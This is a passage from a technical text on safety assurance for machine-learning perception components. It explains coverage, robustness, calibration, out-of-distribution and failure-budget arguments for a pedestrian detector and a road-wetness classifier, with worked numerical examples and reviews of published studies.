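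The data can also cover nearly everything in the wrong proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined simulation data for neural networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. They divided the difference in altitude between two aircraft into 100 bins, and the data reached about 90 per cent of them. But most of the data lay within 500 feet, whereas the target distribution extended to 2,800 feet in each direction. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

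$$D = \sum_b P_b \ln\frac{P_b}{Q_b}$$

where $P_b$ is the share of bin $b$ in the target distribution and $Q_b$ its share in the data. The divergence is zero if the two match. It was 1.04 for the altitude data, and Stefani and colleagues treat anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure. They also calculated Cramér's V, which compares the same shares in a different way, and by that measure the data were "good". The verdict thus depends on the choice of measure, and also on the target distribution, which they based on expert judgement because they had no representative flight data.

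Neither measure shows whether a mismatch makes the component look better or worse than it is. The previous section's test used equal numbers of encounters in daylight, darkness, rain and snow. For the region with 70 per cent daylight, the divergence is 0.55, which counts as a failure, although the test overstates the failure rate there (0.5 per cent measured, 0.22 per cent in operation). For the region with 40 per cent snow, the divergence is 0.11, which counts as good, although the test understates the failure rate (0.5 per cent measured, 0.61 per cent in operation). Developers should therefore use the divergence to find mismatches and then work out how each one affects the failure rate.

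The variables can also describe how road users interact. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) represents traffic scenes as networks of road users and compares the patterns in real driving data from Argoverse with those in simulated scenes from CARLA. One pattern, in which one of four vehicles cuts out at an intersection, occurred in 8.2 per cent of the real scenes but only 0.3 per cent of the simulated ones, so a tester who relied on the simulated scenes would see it about 27 times less often than in the real data.

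### Systematic weakness on a class of inputs

A slice is a set of inputs with something in common, such as all pedestrians in wheelchairs. A component's average failure rate can be low even when its failure rate on one slice is dangerously high. For example, *AI Hazard Management* cites evidence that standard detectors found pedestrians with light skin more reliably than those with dark skin.

If the data have labels for the seven variables, the developers can calculate recall for each of the 20 values and 167 pairs. This method finds only weaknesses that the variables describe. Willers and colleagues point out that people analyse a scene in terms of weather, light and objects, while a network processes pixel values, so an input that is hard for the network may look ordinary to a person.

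Slice discovery searches for weak slices without such labels. A program records the activity that each test image produces in one of the network's later layers, groups images with similar activity, and calculates the failure rate in each group. The developers look at the images in the worst groups and try to name what they have in common, such as people pushing bicycles. They then collect new images that fit the description and measure the failure rate again.

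This last step is essential because the search produces false leads. Suppose the program sorts the 40,000 encounters into 1,000 groups of 40, and the detector's failure rate is 0.5 per cent in all of them. About 18 groups will still contain two or more failures by chance, so they will seem to have a failure rate of at least 5 per cent. The developers can test each suspicious description on 100 new encounters. Three or more failures will occur only 1.4 per cent of the time if the true rate is 0.5 per cent, but 88 per cent of the time if it is 5 per cent.

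A recent test of language models shows how strongly failures can cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but the score fell to 86 per cent on average when a model had to solve all four variants of a task four times each.

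If errors occurred independently, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get all 16 answers right in 61 per cent of families. The actual figure is much higher because the models fail repeatedly on some families and almost never on the rest. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a developer would know to examine that first. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model had failed during development, so none of these percentages is a failure rate in ordinary use.

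### Natural disturbances

Brittleness means a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. To measure it for natural disturbances, developers take inputs that the component handles correctly, add blur, noise or artificial rain at several strengths, and count the new errors. They usually report the average over all disturbances, which can hide how many inputs are vulnerable.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) demonstrated this with four models that answer questions about photographs. Wan and Wang disturbed the photographs and the wording of 1,500 questions in five ways each, at four strengths. Each question therefore had 40 tests with a single disturbance and 400 that combined a disturbed photograph with disturbed wording. In one case, slight blur in the photograph and a few wrong characters in the question were harmless separately, but together they changed a model's answer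 from "black" to "brown".

Two of the models, from Alibaba's Qwen series, passed fewer questions than their averages suggest. Of the questions that passed every single-disturbance test, 26 to 29 per cent failed under at least one combination. Yet fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests on these questions failed, which means that the questions that failed did so under an average of at most about nine of the 400 combinations. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90 per cent failed again, so most of the failures were not random.

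Testing only the strongest disturbances did not solve the problem. Among the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at full strength, 11 to 14 per cent failed under some weaker combination. This happened partly because a stronger disturbance did not always include the weaker one. Typing errors, for example, could fall on different letters.

Covering arrays also did poorly. Arrays of 25 combinations, which contained every pair of settings for the type and strength of the two disturbances, found only 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. Running the strongest combinations first found 65 to 68 per cent with the same number of tests, and an order learned from the failures of other models found about 80 per cent. Developers should therefore keep the full record of which disturbances caused failures in earlier versions of a component, so that it can guide the next test.

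The percentages apply to fairly small question-answering models and don't carry over to a pedestrian detector, but the method does. For each encounter, developers can record which disturbances in a fixed set, if any, make the detector miss the person. The share of encounters with at least one miss shows how widespread the weakness is. The average miss rate across all the disturbances shows how often the detector would miss a person if the disturbances were equally common.

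### Adversarial changes

Unlike natural disturbances, adversarial changes are designed to cause an error. Opinions differ on how far a safety case has to address them. In the train example, Schnitzer and colleagues exclude them because an attack on the track detector was rated very unlikely in the risk analysis. Willers and colleagues take them more seriously for cars, because an attacker can put a printed pattern on a wall or road sign without breaking into any vehicle. A company's safety and security teams at least have to agree on who covers attacks.

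The local robustness of a component at a given input is the size of the smallest change to that input that turns a correct output into a wrong one. It is usually too hard to calculate exactly, but developers can find upper and lower bounds. The size of the change used in a successful attack is an upper bound. If a verification program proves that no change up to a certain size can cause an error, that size is a lower bound.

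A network with two inputs and two internal units is small enough to calculate by hand:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1-x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.4$$

The network reports a pedestrian if $s$ is at least zero. For the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.5$, the units have the values 1.5 and 0.5, so $s = 0.6$ and the network reports a pedestrian.

An attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose an attack program increases $\varepsilon$ in steps of 0.1 and first succeeds at 0.4, by lowering $x_2$ to 0.1, which gives $s = -0.2$. This proves that the local robustness is below 0.4. The failed attempts at smaller values of $\varepsilon$ generally don't prove robustness at those values, because the program can miss a change that would have worked.

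A simple verification method calculates the range of each unit and passes these ranges on to the next layer. With changes of up to $\varepsilon$, $h_1$ is at least $1.5-2\varepsilon$ and $h_2$ is at most $0.5+2\varepsilon$. The score is therefore at least

$$(1.5-2\varepsilon) - (0.5+2\varepsilon) - 0.4 = 0.6 - 4\varepsilon$$

which stays at or above zero up to $\varepsilon = 0.15$. The local robustness thus lies between 0.15 and 0.4. The exact value is 0.3, because $x_1$ cancels out near this input and the score is simply $2x_2 - 0.4$. The method gives only half that value because it allows $x_1$ to be low in one unit and high in the other at the same time. In a network with many layers, this kind of slack accumulates. More precise methods reduce it but need more computing time.

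If the validation target is a tolerance of 0.1, the proof shows that it is met. A target of 0.5 cannot be met, since the attack succeeded at 0.4. A target of 0.2 remains undecided until the developers find a better proof or a better attack. Across a whole test set, if an attack of the required size succeeds on 300 of 1,000 images and the verification program proves 450 others safe, then between 45 and 70 per cent of the images are robust.

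Such a proof covers only the changes specified in its definition, typically small changes in pixel brightness, and only the inputs that the developers tested. It does not cover a pedestrian who turns around or opens an umbrella. It also does not show that the output is correct, because a detector that misses a person in a dark coat under every small change to the image still counts as robust.

### Confidence values

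A component's confidence values are calibrated if they match its success rate. In Burton's example, about 80 per cent of the objects that a detector reports with a confidence of 0.8 should be real. Networks are often overconfident, which matters if a later stage uses the confidence to decide whether to trust the camera or the radar.

To measure calibration, developers sort the detections into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence of each group with the share of correct detections. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the size of the groups:

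$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{correct}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects. It reports 600 with a confidence of 0.95, and 90 per cent of these are real. It reports another 300 with a confidence of 0.8, of which 70 per cent are real, and the last 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 55 per cent are real. The error is $0.6\cdot 0.05 + 0.3\cdot 0.10 + 0.1\cdot 0.05 = 0.065$, so the confidence is too high in all three groups, by 6.5 percentage points on average.

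Temperature scaling, the measure in Burton's table, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into confidence values. If the raw scores of two classes differ by 4, the usual conversion gives the higher one a confidence of 98 per cent. Dividing the scores by 2 first reduces this to 88 per cent. The developers choose the constant that best fits a separate set of labelled data. The class with the highest score stays the same, so a network that misclassifies a cyclist as a road sign still does so, but with less confidence.

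This is why Burton's table pairs temperature scaling with the remaining error rate, the share of all inputs that the component gets wrong with a confidence above the chosen threshold. The remaining accuracy rate is the share it gets right above the threshold. If 9,000 of 10,000 classifications exceed the threshold and 90 of those are wrong, the remaining error rate is 0.9 per cent and the remaining accuracy rate is 89.1 per cent. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, so developers need a target for each.

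A detector can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in particular conditions. Suppose two-thirds of the detections with a confidence of 0.8 occur in daylight, where 90 per cent are correct, and one-third at night, where 60 per cent are correct. Overall, 80 per cent are correct, so the calibration error for this group is zero, even though the detector is badly overconfident at night. Developers should therefore calculate the error separately for each important condition. The calibration error also doesn't account for missed pedestrians, because a detector gives no confidence value for a person it fails to detect.

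### Unfamiliar inputs

Confidence values are least reliable on inputs unlike the training data. Willers and colleagues note that a common type of network can produce arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from anything it was trained on. Abrecht and colleagues add that the usual conversion into confidence values assumes a fixed set of classes, so an object outside those classes still receives one of their labels.

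Developers can test how well the detector detects an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian by leaving that kind out of its training data. For instance, they can train a version without any wheelchair users and then measure its recall on 1,000 of them. The result depends on which kind they leave out, so they need to repeat the test with several kinds. Unfamiliar cases in operation may still be harder than any that were absent from its training data in these tests.

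A separate test measures whether the component can recognise unfamiliar inputs. The component gives each input a score, such as the distance between the network's internal activity on that input and its activity on training images. The most common metric is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Another metric is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass.

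These metrics do not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, although their rarity affects how useful the result is. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 encounters are unfamiliar and that the component recognises 45 of them, but also rejects 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It then raises about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is genuine. If the car slowed down at every alarm, it would slow down needlessly in about one encounter in twenty.

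An unfamiliar input also does not always cause a dangerous error. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a new road sign requiring drivers to stop for another sign that requires the same, so the car still behaves correctly. Developers should therefore record separately how many of the failures on unfamiliar inputs the score would have flagged, because a score that flags 45 of 50 unfamiliar encounters may still not flag the five in which the detector misses a person.

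### Spurious cues

A network can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. If most pedestrians in the training images stand on a pavement, the network may learn to use the pavement as a sign of a person. It then performs well on test images from the same streets but may miss someone on a motorway.

Developers can test for this by changing only the suspected cue. Burton and colleagues masked people's legs and recorded activity inside the network, but counting errors is a stronger test. Suppose developers replace the pavement with asphalt behind 1,000 pedestrians in existing images. If the detector now misses 80 people it found before and finds 10 it missed before, recall has dropped by 7 percentage points. Because the same people appear in both versions, differences in size, clothing or posture can't explain the drop.

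The editing itself can cause errors, though, for instance because the edges of the cut-out person look unnatural. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) deals with this by comparing edited images with other edited images. It combines objects with various backgrounds and measures how much the accuracy of image classifiers falls when each class of object gets the backgrounds that make it hardest to recognise. On photographs not used in any earlier composite, accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower with the hardest pairing than with random pairings (lower confidence bound 4.8 points). Since all the compared images are composites, unnatural edges are unlikely to explain the drop.

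However, the hardest pairing was not clearly worse than the worst random one. Accuracy fell below the average over all combinations by 6.7 points with the hardest pairing and 5.5 points with the worst random one, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. A modest number of random background swaps may therefore reveal most of the dependence on the background without an elaborate search. Developers would still need to repeat the test with the actual component, because a classifier that names the object in a photograph may rely on the background more or less than a detector that has to locate a person in it.

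## Checking whether the insufficiency evidence supports the safety claim

By this stage the developers have a list of weaknesses, a metric for each and a validation target for each metric. Suppose the detector reaches every target. To conclude that it fails rarely enough, they need four premises:

- The list includes the weaknesses behind nearly all of the failures.
- Each metric measures the weakness it claims to measure.
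- Better values of the metric go with fewer safety-relevant failures.
- A detector that meets all the targets together also meets the acceptance criterion.

Precise measurements do not establish these premises. Burton and Herd explain this with a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The first two levels cover randomness and the confidence interval around a measured value. The third covers how complete the evidence is, and the fourth covers our knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work. A developer may know to within one percentage point how often sensor noise makes a detector miss people in a test, but still not know whether noise causes failures on the road.

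### Whether the list is complete enough

Developers cannot list weaknesses that nobody has thought of. Burton and Herd see a risk of outright ignorance for a pedestrian detector, because people can define "pedestrian" only in words, and the definition may leave out something relevant.

Developers can check the list of weaknesses for gaps by counting the failures it doesn't explain, although this won't tell them how many weaknesses are missing. Suppose they trace 180 of the 200 failures in the record of 40,000 encounters to listed weaknesses. The other 20 give an unexplained failure rate of 0.05 per cent, with an upper bound of 0.07 per cent. The count is useful only if the listed weaknesses are specific, since "poor generalisation" would explain almost any failure. The developers should also test their explanations. If they think the detector missed someone because a parked car hid the person's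 legs, they can check whether it detects the same person once the legs come into view.

For strict targets, this check needs too much data. If the tolerable failure rate is $10^{-5}$ and unlisted causes may contribute a tenth of it, the developers need about 3 million encounters without an unexplained failure. For unknown weaknesses, the argument from insufficiencies therefore has the same limit as direct measurement.

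Burton and Herd respond by proposing a simpler task. If the detector has to find every obstacle, human or not, the definition of a pedestrian matters much less, and someone in an animal costume is no longer a special case. Developers then have to decide whether a drifting plastic bag is an obstacle, but a mistake about a bag is usually less serious. They also suggest restricting the operating conditions and continuing to collect observations after release.

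### Whether a metric measures what it claims to measure

One way to test a metric is to change the property it should measure and check whether its value changes accordingly. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) did this with three metrics for the variety of a set of images. The researchers started with sets of 100 images from a single class, such as deer, and gradually replaced images until the sets contained all ten classes. One metric, geometric diversity, rose steadily. Another, based on how well the images compress together, did not rise consistently, so it would be weak evidence that a developer's test set is varied.

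Neuron coverage has a similar problem. It is the share of a network's internal units that respond above some threshold to at least one test input, and its inventors modelled it on the share of a program's code that a test executes. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs are enough to bring it close to 100 per cent, so it can hardly distinguish a thorough test from a tiny one. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed neural coverage as a replacement, which measures how widely the units' responses vary and how they vary together. The paper reported that neural coverage tracks both the diversity of a test set and its ability to reveal faults.

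Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute that the replacement measures coverage. If two test inputs produce responses of +10 and −10 in one unit, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with responses of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. The metric's designers avoid such drops by ignoring any input that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the inputs. For these four inputs, it is 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first and 100 if +10 and −10 do.

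The order of the inputs also affected the metric in real networks. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.4 per cent below the highest. More than 89 per cent of the total came from the last layer, although the metric should reflect every layer. The metric also has no maximum, so developers have no natural point to stop testing. Neural coverage is the only metric that meets all eight requirements its designers set for such metrics, but they did not require a maximum value or a result that is independent of input order. Kim and colleagues still consider it useful for guiding programs that search for new test images, but it is unsuitable as a validation target.

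### Artificial and natural disturbances

A metric can measure a property correctly and still be irrelevant to safety. Robustness to artificial disturbances is a good test case because developers use it to argue that a detector will cope with real weather.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how artificial and real disturbances affect networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or person. They trained the networks on Cityscapes, then tested them on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial disturbances of medium strength and on ACDC, a set of photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The table gives the correlation between the networks' scores on the two kinds of image, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

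| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the high average that researchers no longer need to collect images in bad weather. That conclusion may be reasonable for choosing between networks, but it is too strong for a safety argument. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and less well than artificial frost did. These results undermine the assumption that an artificial disturbance can stand in for the natural condition it imitates. Images with altered brightness are little help to a developer who has to show that a detector works at night.

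Even a perfect correlation would not justify a validation target. If every network scored 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation would be 1, but a network that just met a target of 60 in artificial snow would score only 40 in real snow. Some of the correlation may also arise because more accurate networks tend to do better on any kind of image. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same strong correlation, but it uses the same two data sets, so it adds little independent support. Developers can use artificial disturbances to find weaknesses and compare versions, but they have to set and check the target on real images of the condition.

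### Coverage, attacks and failures

*Black-Box Testing* also examined whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults. For each of six combinations of network and image data, the researchers drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes. They grouped the misclassified images by similarity and counted each group as one fault. Across seven coverage metrics, this gave 210 comparisons. Only 18 showed a significant positive correlation between coverage and the number of faults found, though chance alone would produce about five. For the original neuron coverage metric, 2 of 30 comparisons showed such a correlation.

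Geometric diversity correlated significantly with the number of faults in all 30 of its comparisons. But the correlations were modest. For four of the six combinations they were between 0.25 and 0.39, so diversity accounted for only about 6 to 15 per cent of the variation in rank. Diversity is a sensible guide for choosing test images, but it describes the test set, and even a very diverse test set doesn't support a safety claim if the detector does badly on it.

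There is less evidence on whether resistance to attacks predicts failures in ordinary use, although Burton's analysis of the pedestrian detector uses this resistance as a metric for missed pedestrians. Kim and colleagues warn that testing only with attacks can leave out difficult ordinary inputs that no attack would generate.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty copies of an image classifier. Ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and images with attack-like noise too weak to change the original network's answer exposed 46. The noisy images were therefore about as useful as ordinary ones for finding these artificial faults, but the experiment did not measure whether more resistant networks fail less often.

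Developers can examine the link on their own detector. Suppose they measure how large a change each of the 40,000 test images tolerates, and 120 of the 200 failures occur among the 4,000 least tolerant. The failure rate is 3 per cent in that group and 0.22 per cent in the rest, so low tolerance is a warning sign. But the other 80 failures occur on images rated as robust. Even if extra training made the least tolerant images as reliable as the others, the overall rate would fall only from 0.5 to 0.22 per cent.

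Burton and Herd raise the same question about monitors for unfamiliar inputs. They recommend targeted experiments to measure how often such inputs lead to wrong outputs and how often they occur in operation.

A link between a metric and failures can also disappear once developers optimise the metric. If they add artificial fog to the training images, the detector will probably do better in artificial fog but may not improve in real fog. Burton complains that much machine-learning research improves single properties without making clear whether the result will ever be safe enough. He asks researchers to show that their methods also reduce the overall rate of safety-related failures. Developers should keep some kinds of disturbance out of training and check the link again after each round of improvement.

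### From met targets to a tolerable failure rate

Burton writes the last step as an inductive implication. Without the operation-time measures included in the version quoted earlier, it is

$$\left(E_1 \ge VT_1 \,\wedge\, \dots \,\wedge\, E_n \ge VT_n\right) \;\Rightarrow_{ind}\; 1-\lambda \ge AC$$

Each $E_k$ comes from the trained model and its own sample of inputs, whereas $\lambda$ describes the whole component in operation. The step Burton calls a "leap of faith" is therefore an inference from several samples to all inputs, and from the model to the component, which also includes a tracker and other processing.

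Developers can make much of this leap explicit by dividing the tolerable failure rate among the causes:

$$\lambda \le \sum_k q_k\, r_k + \rho$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of encounters that contain the triggering condition of weakness $k$, $r_k$ is the rate at which the weakness causes a failure in those encounters, and $\rho$ is the rate of failures from causes that are not on the list. The formula counts a failure with two causes twice, so it errs on the safe side. For a limit of 0.6 per cent, an invented budget might look like this:

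| Cause | Share of encounters | Permitted failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden legs | 5% | 4% | 0.20% |
| Darkness | 20% | 1% | 0.20% |
| Dirty lens | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Causes not on the list | | | 0.10% |
| Total | | | 0.60% |

The 20 unexplained failures supported an upper bound of 0.07 per cent, which is within the allowance for unlisted causes. However, if each of the four bounds has 95 per cent confidence, the risk that at least one is wrong can reach 20 per cent. To keep that risk to at most 5 per cent, each bound needs 98.75 per cent confidence. The bound for unlisted causes then rises to 0.08 per cent, which is still within the allowance.

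With the budget, developers can answer the objection that validation targets are often arbitrary. If someone asks why the detector is allowed to fail in 4 per cent of encounters with hidden legs, they can point to the calculation. They cannot justify targets for neuron coverage or calibration error this way, because nobody knows how to convert these measures into a failure rate. Burton likewise expects measures of what happens inside a network mainly to support other evidence.

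The budget still depends on the operational profile, since hidden legs may be more common than the assumed 5 per cent. The permitted rates also have to hold when conditions coincide. Wan and Wang found that two disturbances that are harmless separately can cause an error together, so testing hidden legs in daylight does not show that the detector's failure rate stays below 4 per cent at night.

Improving one property can also make another worse. If the developers lower the confidence threshold, the detector finds more people with hidden legs but reports more phantom pedestrians. Burton treats safety assurance as an optimisation of conflicting properties. The developers have to measure all the properties on the same frozen version of the detector. If one version meets the target for hidden legs and another meets the target for phantom pedestrians, neither result helps to show that any version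 meets both.

### Recognising a wet road from tyre noise

The argument comes closest to working when the task is small and engineers can understand the model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) describes a component that uses microphones in the wheel housings to judge whether the road is dry, so that the car can adapt its suspension or spoiler. An earlier version had little influence on the car and needed only ordinary quality management. The developers wanted to give the component more influence, which raised its main safety requirement to level B. That requirement is never to report "dry" when the road isn't.

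To list the possible weaknesses, the developers divided the influences on the sound into the tyres, the road surface and the medium through which the sound travels, then divided these into properties such as tyre pressure and rubber mixture. This produced too many combinations to test, so experts reduced the number by judging which properties could affect each other. For example, only the smallest and largest tyres were tested because there was no sign that tyre size interacted with the other properties. The developers then drove on real roads and refined the list whenever the component behaved in a way the list could not explain.

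The model is simple. Training produces a typical pattern of sound features for a dry road, called a prototype, and the component reports "dry" only if a new sound is close enough to it. The engineers could inspect the prototype to see whether it resembled the sound of a dry road. The model is also continuous, meaning that a small change in the features cannot cause a large jump in the distance from the prototype. Suppose the limit is a distance of 0.5 and the sound of a wet road lies at 0.8. As long as the prototype stays fixed, the features would have to change by at least 0.3 for the component to report "dry". Developers would need an elaborate verification program to obtain such a bound for a deep network. According to Burton and colleagues, the model's continuity considerably reduced the number of field tests they needed.

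Their analysis also revealed weaknesses. The component adjusts its prototype to the driving situation, and this sometimes moved the "dry" pattern towards the sound of a wet road. The model generalised poorly to new road surfaces. The developers could partly offset such weaknesses because "not dry" is a safe answer. The component reports it when its predictions conflict, and if the road is dry, the car only drives more cautiously than necessary.

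A camera-based pedestrian detector lacks most of these advantages. Nobody can break down the appearance of people in traffic into a short list of physical properties, and a deep network has no prototype for an engineer to compare with a typical pedestrian. Small changes to an image can change the network's output abruptly. The detector also has no equally safe default, because a car that brakes whenever the detector is unsure may be hit from behind.

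The last step remained incomplete even for tyre noise. Burton and colleagues call their assurance case convincing but do not settle how detailed the list of influences must be, what statistical performance the component should demonstrate or when testing may stop. They argue for robustness mainly qualitatively and recommend that outside experts examine the argument. The case is good evidence that developers can support the first three premises for a simple component, but it does not derive a failure rate from them.

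### Causes, remedies and predictions

Although the argument rarely yields a failure rate by itself, it can show developers what to repair. *Black-Box Testing* provides some evidence for this. The researchers grouped similar images that each of two networks had misclassified, then retrained each network on 85 per cent of one group at a time, using its ten largest groups. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 67 and 69 per cent of the remaining images in that group, compared with 28 and 30 per cent of the images in the other groups. The errors in a group therefore seem to share a cause, and fixing some of them also helps with others. A developer would still have to check that the retrained network did not misclassify images it had previously got right.

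Knowing the causes also helps developers predict failure rates in places they have not yet tested. For example, they can use the first section's miss rates for people with and without hidden legs to predict about 155 misses in 10,000 encounters in the district full of parked cars. If they then test there and count 150 misses, the result supports their explanation. If they count 250, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and they should look for a weakness missing from their list.

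## Combining the two by splitting the input domain into situations

The failure budget in the previous section counted a failure with two causes twice. Developers avoid this if they divide the inputs into regions that don't overlap, so that people with hidden legs by day fall into one region and people with hidden legs at night into another. The failure rate is then exactly

$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i$$

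where $w_i$ is the share of operation that falls into region $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate within that region.

Stratified sampling uses the same formula to reduce the number of tests needed. Here the formula combines the two arguments. Developers use the analysis of insufficiencies to help choose the borders between regions, estimate the failure rate in each region from tests, and take the weights from the operational profile. The rates don't all have to come from one random sample. Developers can count failures on the road for common regions, stage encounters for rare ones, and set the rate to 1 where they have no evidence.

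For example, if retraining lowers the invented detector's miss rate for people with hidden legs from 15 to 5 per cent, the failure rate on the test routes halves. In the district full of parked cars, the failure rate falls by almost two-thirds, to 0.545 per cent, which is still just above the limit.

The formula holds for any division into regions, but the estimates that developers put into it depend heavily on which division they choose.

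### Cells of nearly identical inputs

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) splits the input domain into very small regions to estimate the probability that a classifier gets a random input from operation wrong. It demonstrates the method on a puzzle posed by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a unit square, and the classifier has to assign it to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. Given a set of labelled points, the task is to state an upper bound on the probability that the classifier gets the next point wrong.

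The first step is to divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues estimated from the distances between points of different classes that cells had to be smaller than 0.004013. They chose a side of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

The second step estimates each cell's share of operation using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every collected point and adds up the bumps. A cell's estimated share is the height of the resulting surface at its centre multiplied by its area, 0.000016.

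In the third step, a program draws random points from each cell, runs the classifier on them and counts how often the output differs from the cell's correct label. If the collected points in a cell all have the same label, that label applies to the whole cell. If their labels differ, the cell straddles the border between the classes, and the method sets its misclassification probability to 1 as a precaution. If a cell has no collected points, the method uses the classifier's most frequent output there as the correct label.

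The last step combines the estimates and their variances:

$$E[\lambda] = \sum_i E[w_i]\,E[\lambda_i]$$

$$V[\lambda] = \sum_i \left( E[\lambda_i]^2\, V[w_i] + E[w_i]^2\, V[\lambda_i] + V[w_i]\,V[\lambda_i] \right)$$

For the puzzle, Dong and colleagues obtain a misclassification probability of 0.489 per cent, with a 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.490 per cent. The unweighted average over all cells is 0.30 per cent. The weighted figure is higher because most errors occur near the border between the classes, which runs through the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

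But the classifier got 1.8 per cent of the ordinary test points wrong, nearly four times the upper bound. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error and the average over the cells estimate the same probability. Dong and colleagues take the low average as a sign that the classifier is robust, but that does not explain why the test error is so much higher. Until someone does, an assessor should trust the test error. The narrow interval reflects only the random noise in the estimates and would be just as narrow if the assumptions behind them were false.

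### The seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues state their assumptions openly, which makes it possible to check what each one does to the result.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| 1. A minimum distance separates inputs of different classes, and the data are sufficient to estimate it | The cells may be too large |
| 2. The collected data represent operation | The weights are wrong |
| 3. All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same correct label | Some correct outputs count as errors, and some errors as correct |
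| 4. The classifier does better than guessing in every cell | Empty cells can get the wrong label |
| 5. Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | The failure rate within the cell is wrong |
| 6. The estimated rates and shares are independent of each other | The variance is wrong, and may be too small |
| 7. For images, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty | The interval is too narrow |

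The fourth assumption is the most troubling for a safety argument. Suppose the classifier calls every point in an empty cell green although all are red. The vote then labels the cell green, and the method records a failure rate of zero. If such cells make up 1 per cent of operation, the estimate is one percentage point too low. An unnoticed insufficiency could take exactly this form. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest detecting such regions by other means or paying people to label more inputs.

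The weights can be inaccurate even when the data are representative of operation. The bumps in the puzzle have a width of 0.2, or 50 cells. If many inputs fall in a narrow strip along the border between the classes, the bumps spread their weight over a much wider area, and the strip gets too little.

### From points to images

With 250 divisions per dimension, ten dimensions already give about $10^{24}$ cells, and an image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They compress handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) to 8 numbers and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) to 16, and estimate how common each image is in this smaller space. They then pick $k$ images at random and estimate by multilevel splitting how often small pixel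 changes around each one cause an error. The result is a weighted average:

$$E[\lambda] = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

All the cells now surround images that the developers have collected, so the estimate does not cover inputs unlike those images. The weighting also seems to count common inputs twice. If the collected images follow the operational profile, as the second assumption requires, a random choice already picks common images more often, and those images then also receive larger weights.

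Suppose, for example, that the input domain has two regions of equal size. The easy region accounts for 80 per cent of operation and has a failure rate of 1 per cent, while the difficult region accounts for 20 per cent and has a failure rate of 11 per cent. The true overall rate is 3 per cent. Selecting images at random and then weighting them gives the regions influence in the ratio $0.8^2 : 0.2^2$, or 16 to 1, which produces an estimate of about 1.6 per cent. The unweighted average of the selected images would have been correct.

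The fifth assumption also affects which of two networks looks safer. Dong and colleagues trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on images altered to provoke errors. The second got 16.3 per cent of the ordinary test images wrong and the first only 8.5 per cent, yet the second had the lower estimated failure rate in operation. That ranking is right only if real inputs resemble collected images with random pixel changes.

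Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that recognises objects such as pipes and gas canisters, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training on altered images lowered the estimated failure rate of the underwater robot's detector. For the wheeled robot, it reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 and raised the estimated failure rate. In both studies the estimates stabilised as the number of sampled images grew, but Dong and colleagues did not compare them with failures counted on later missions.

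### Situations that people can name

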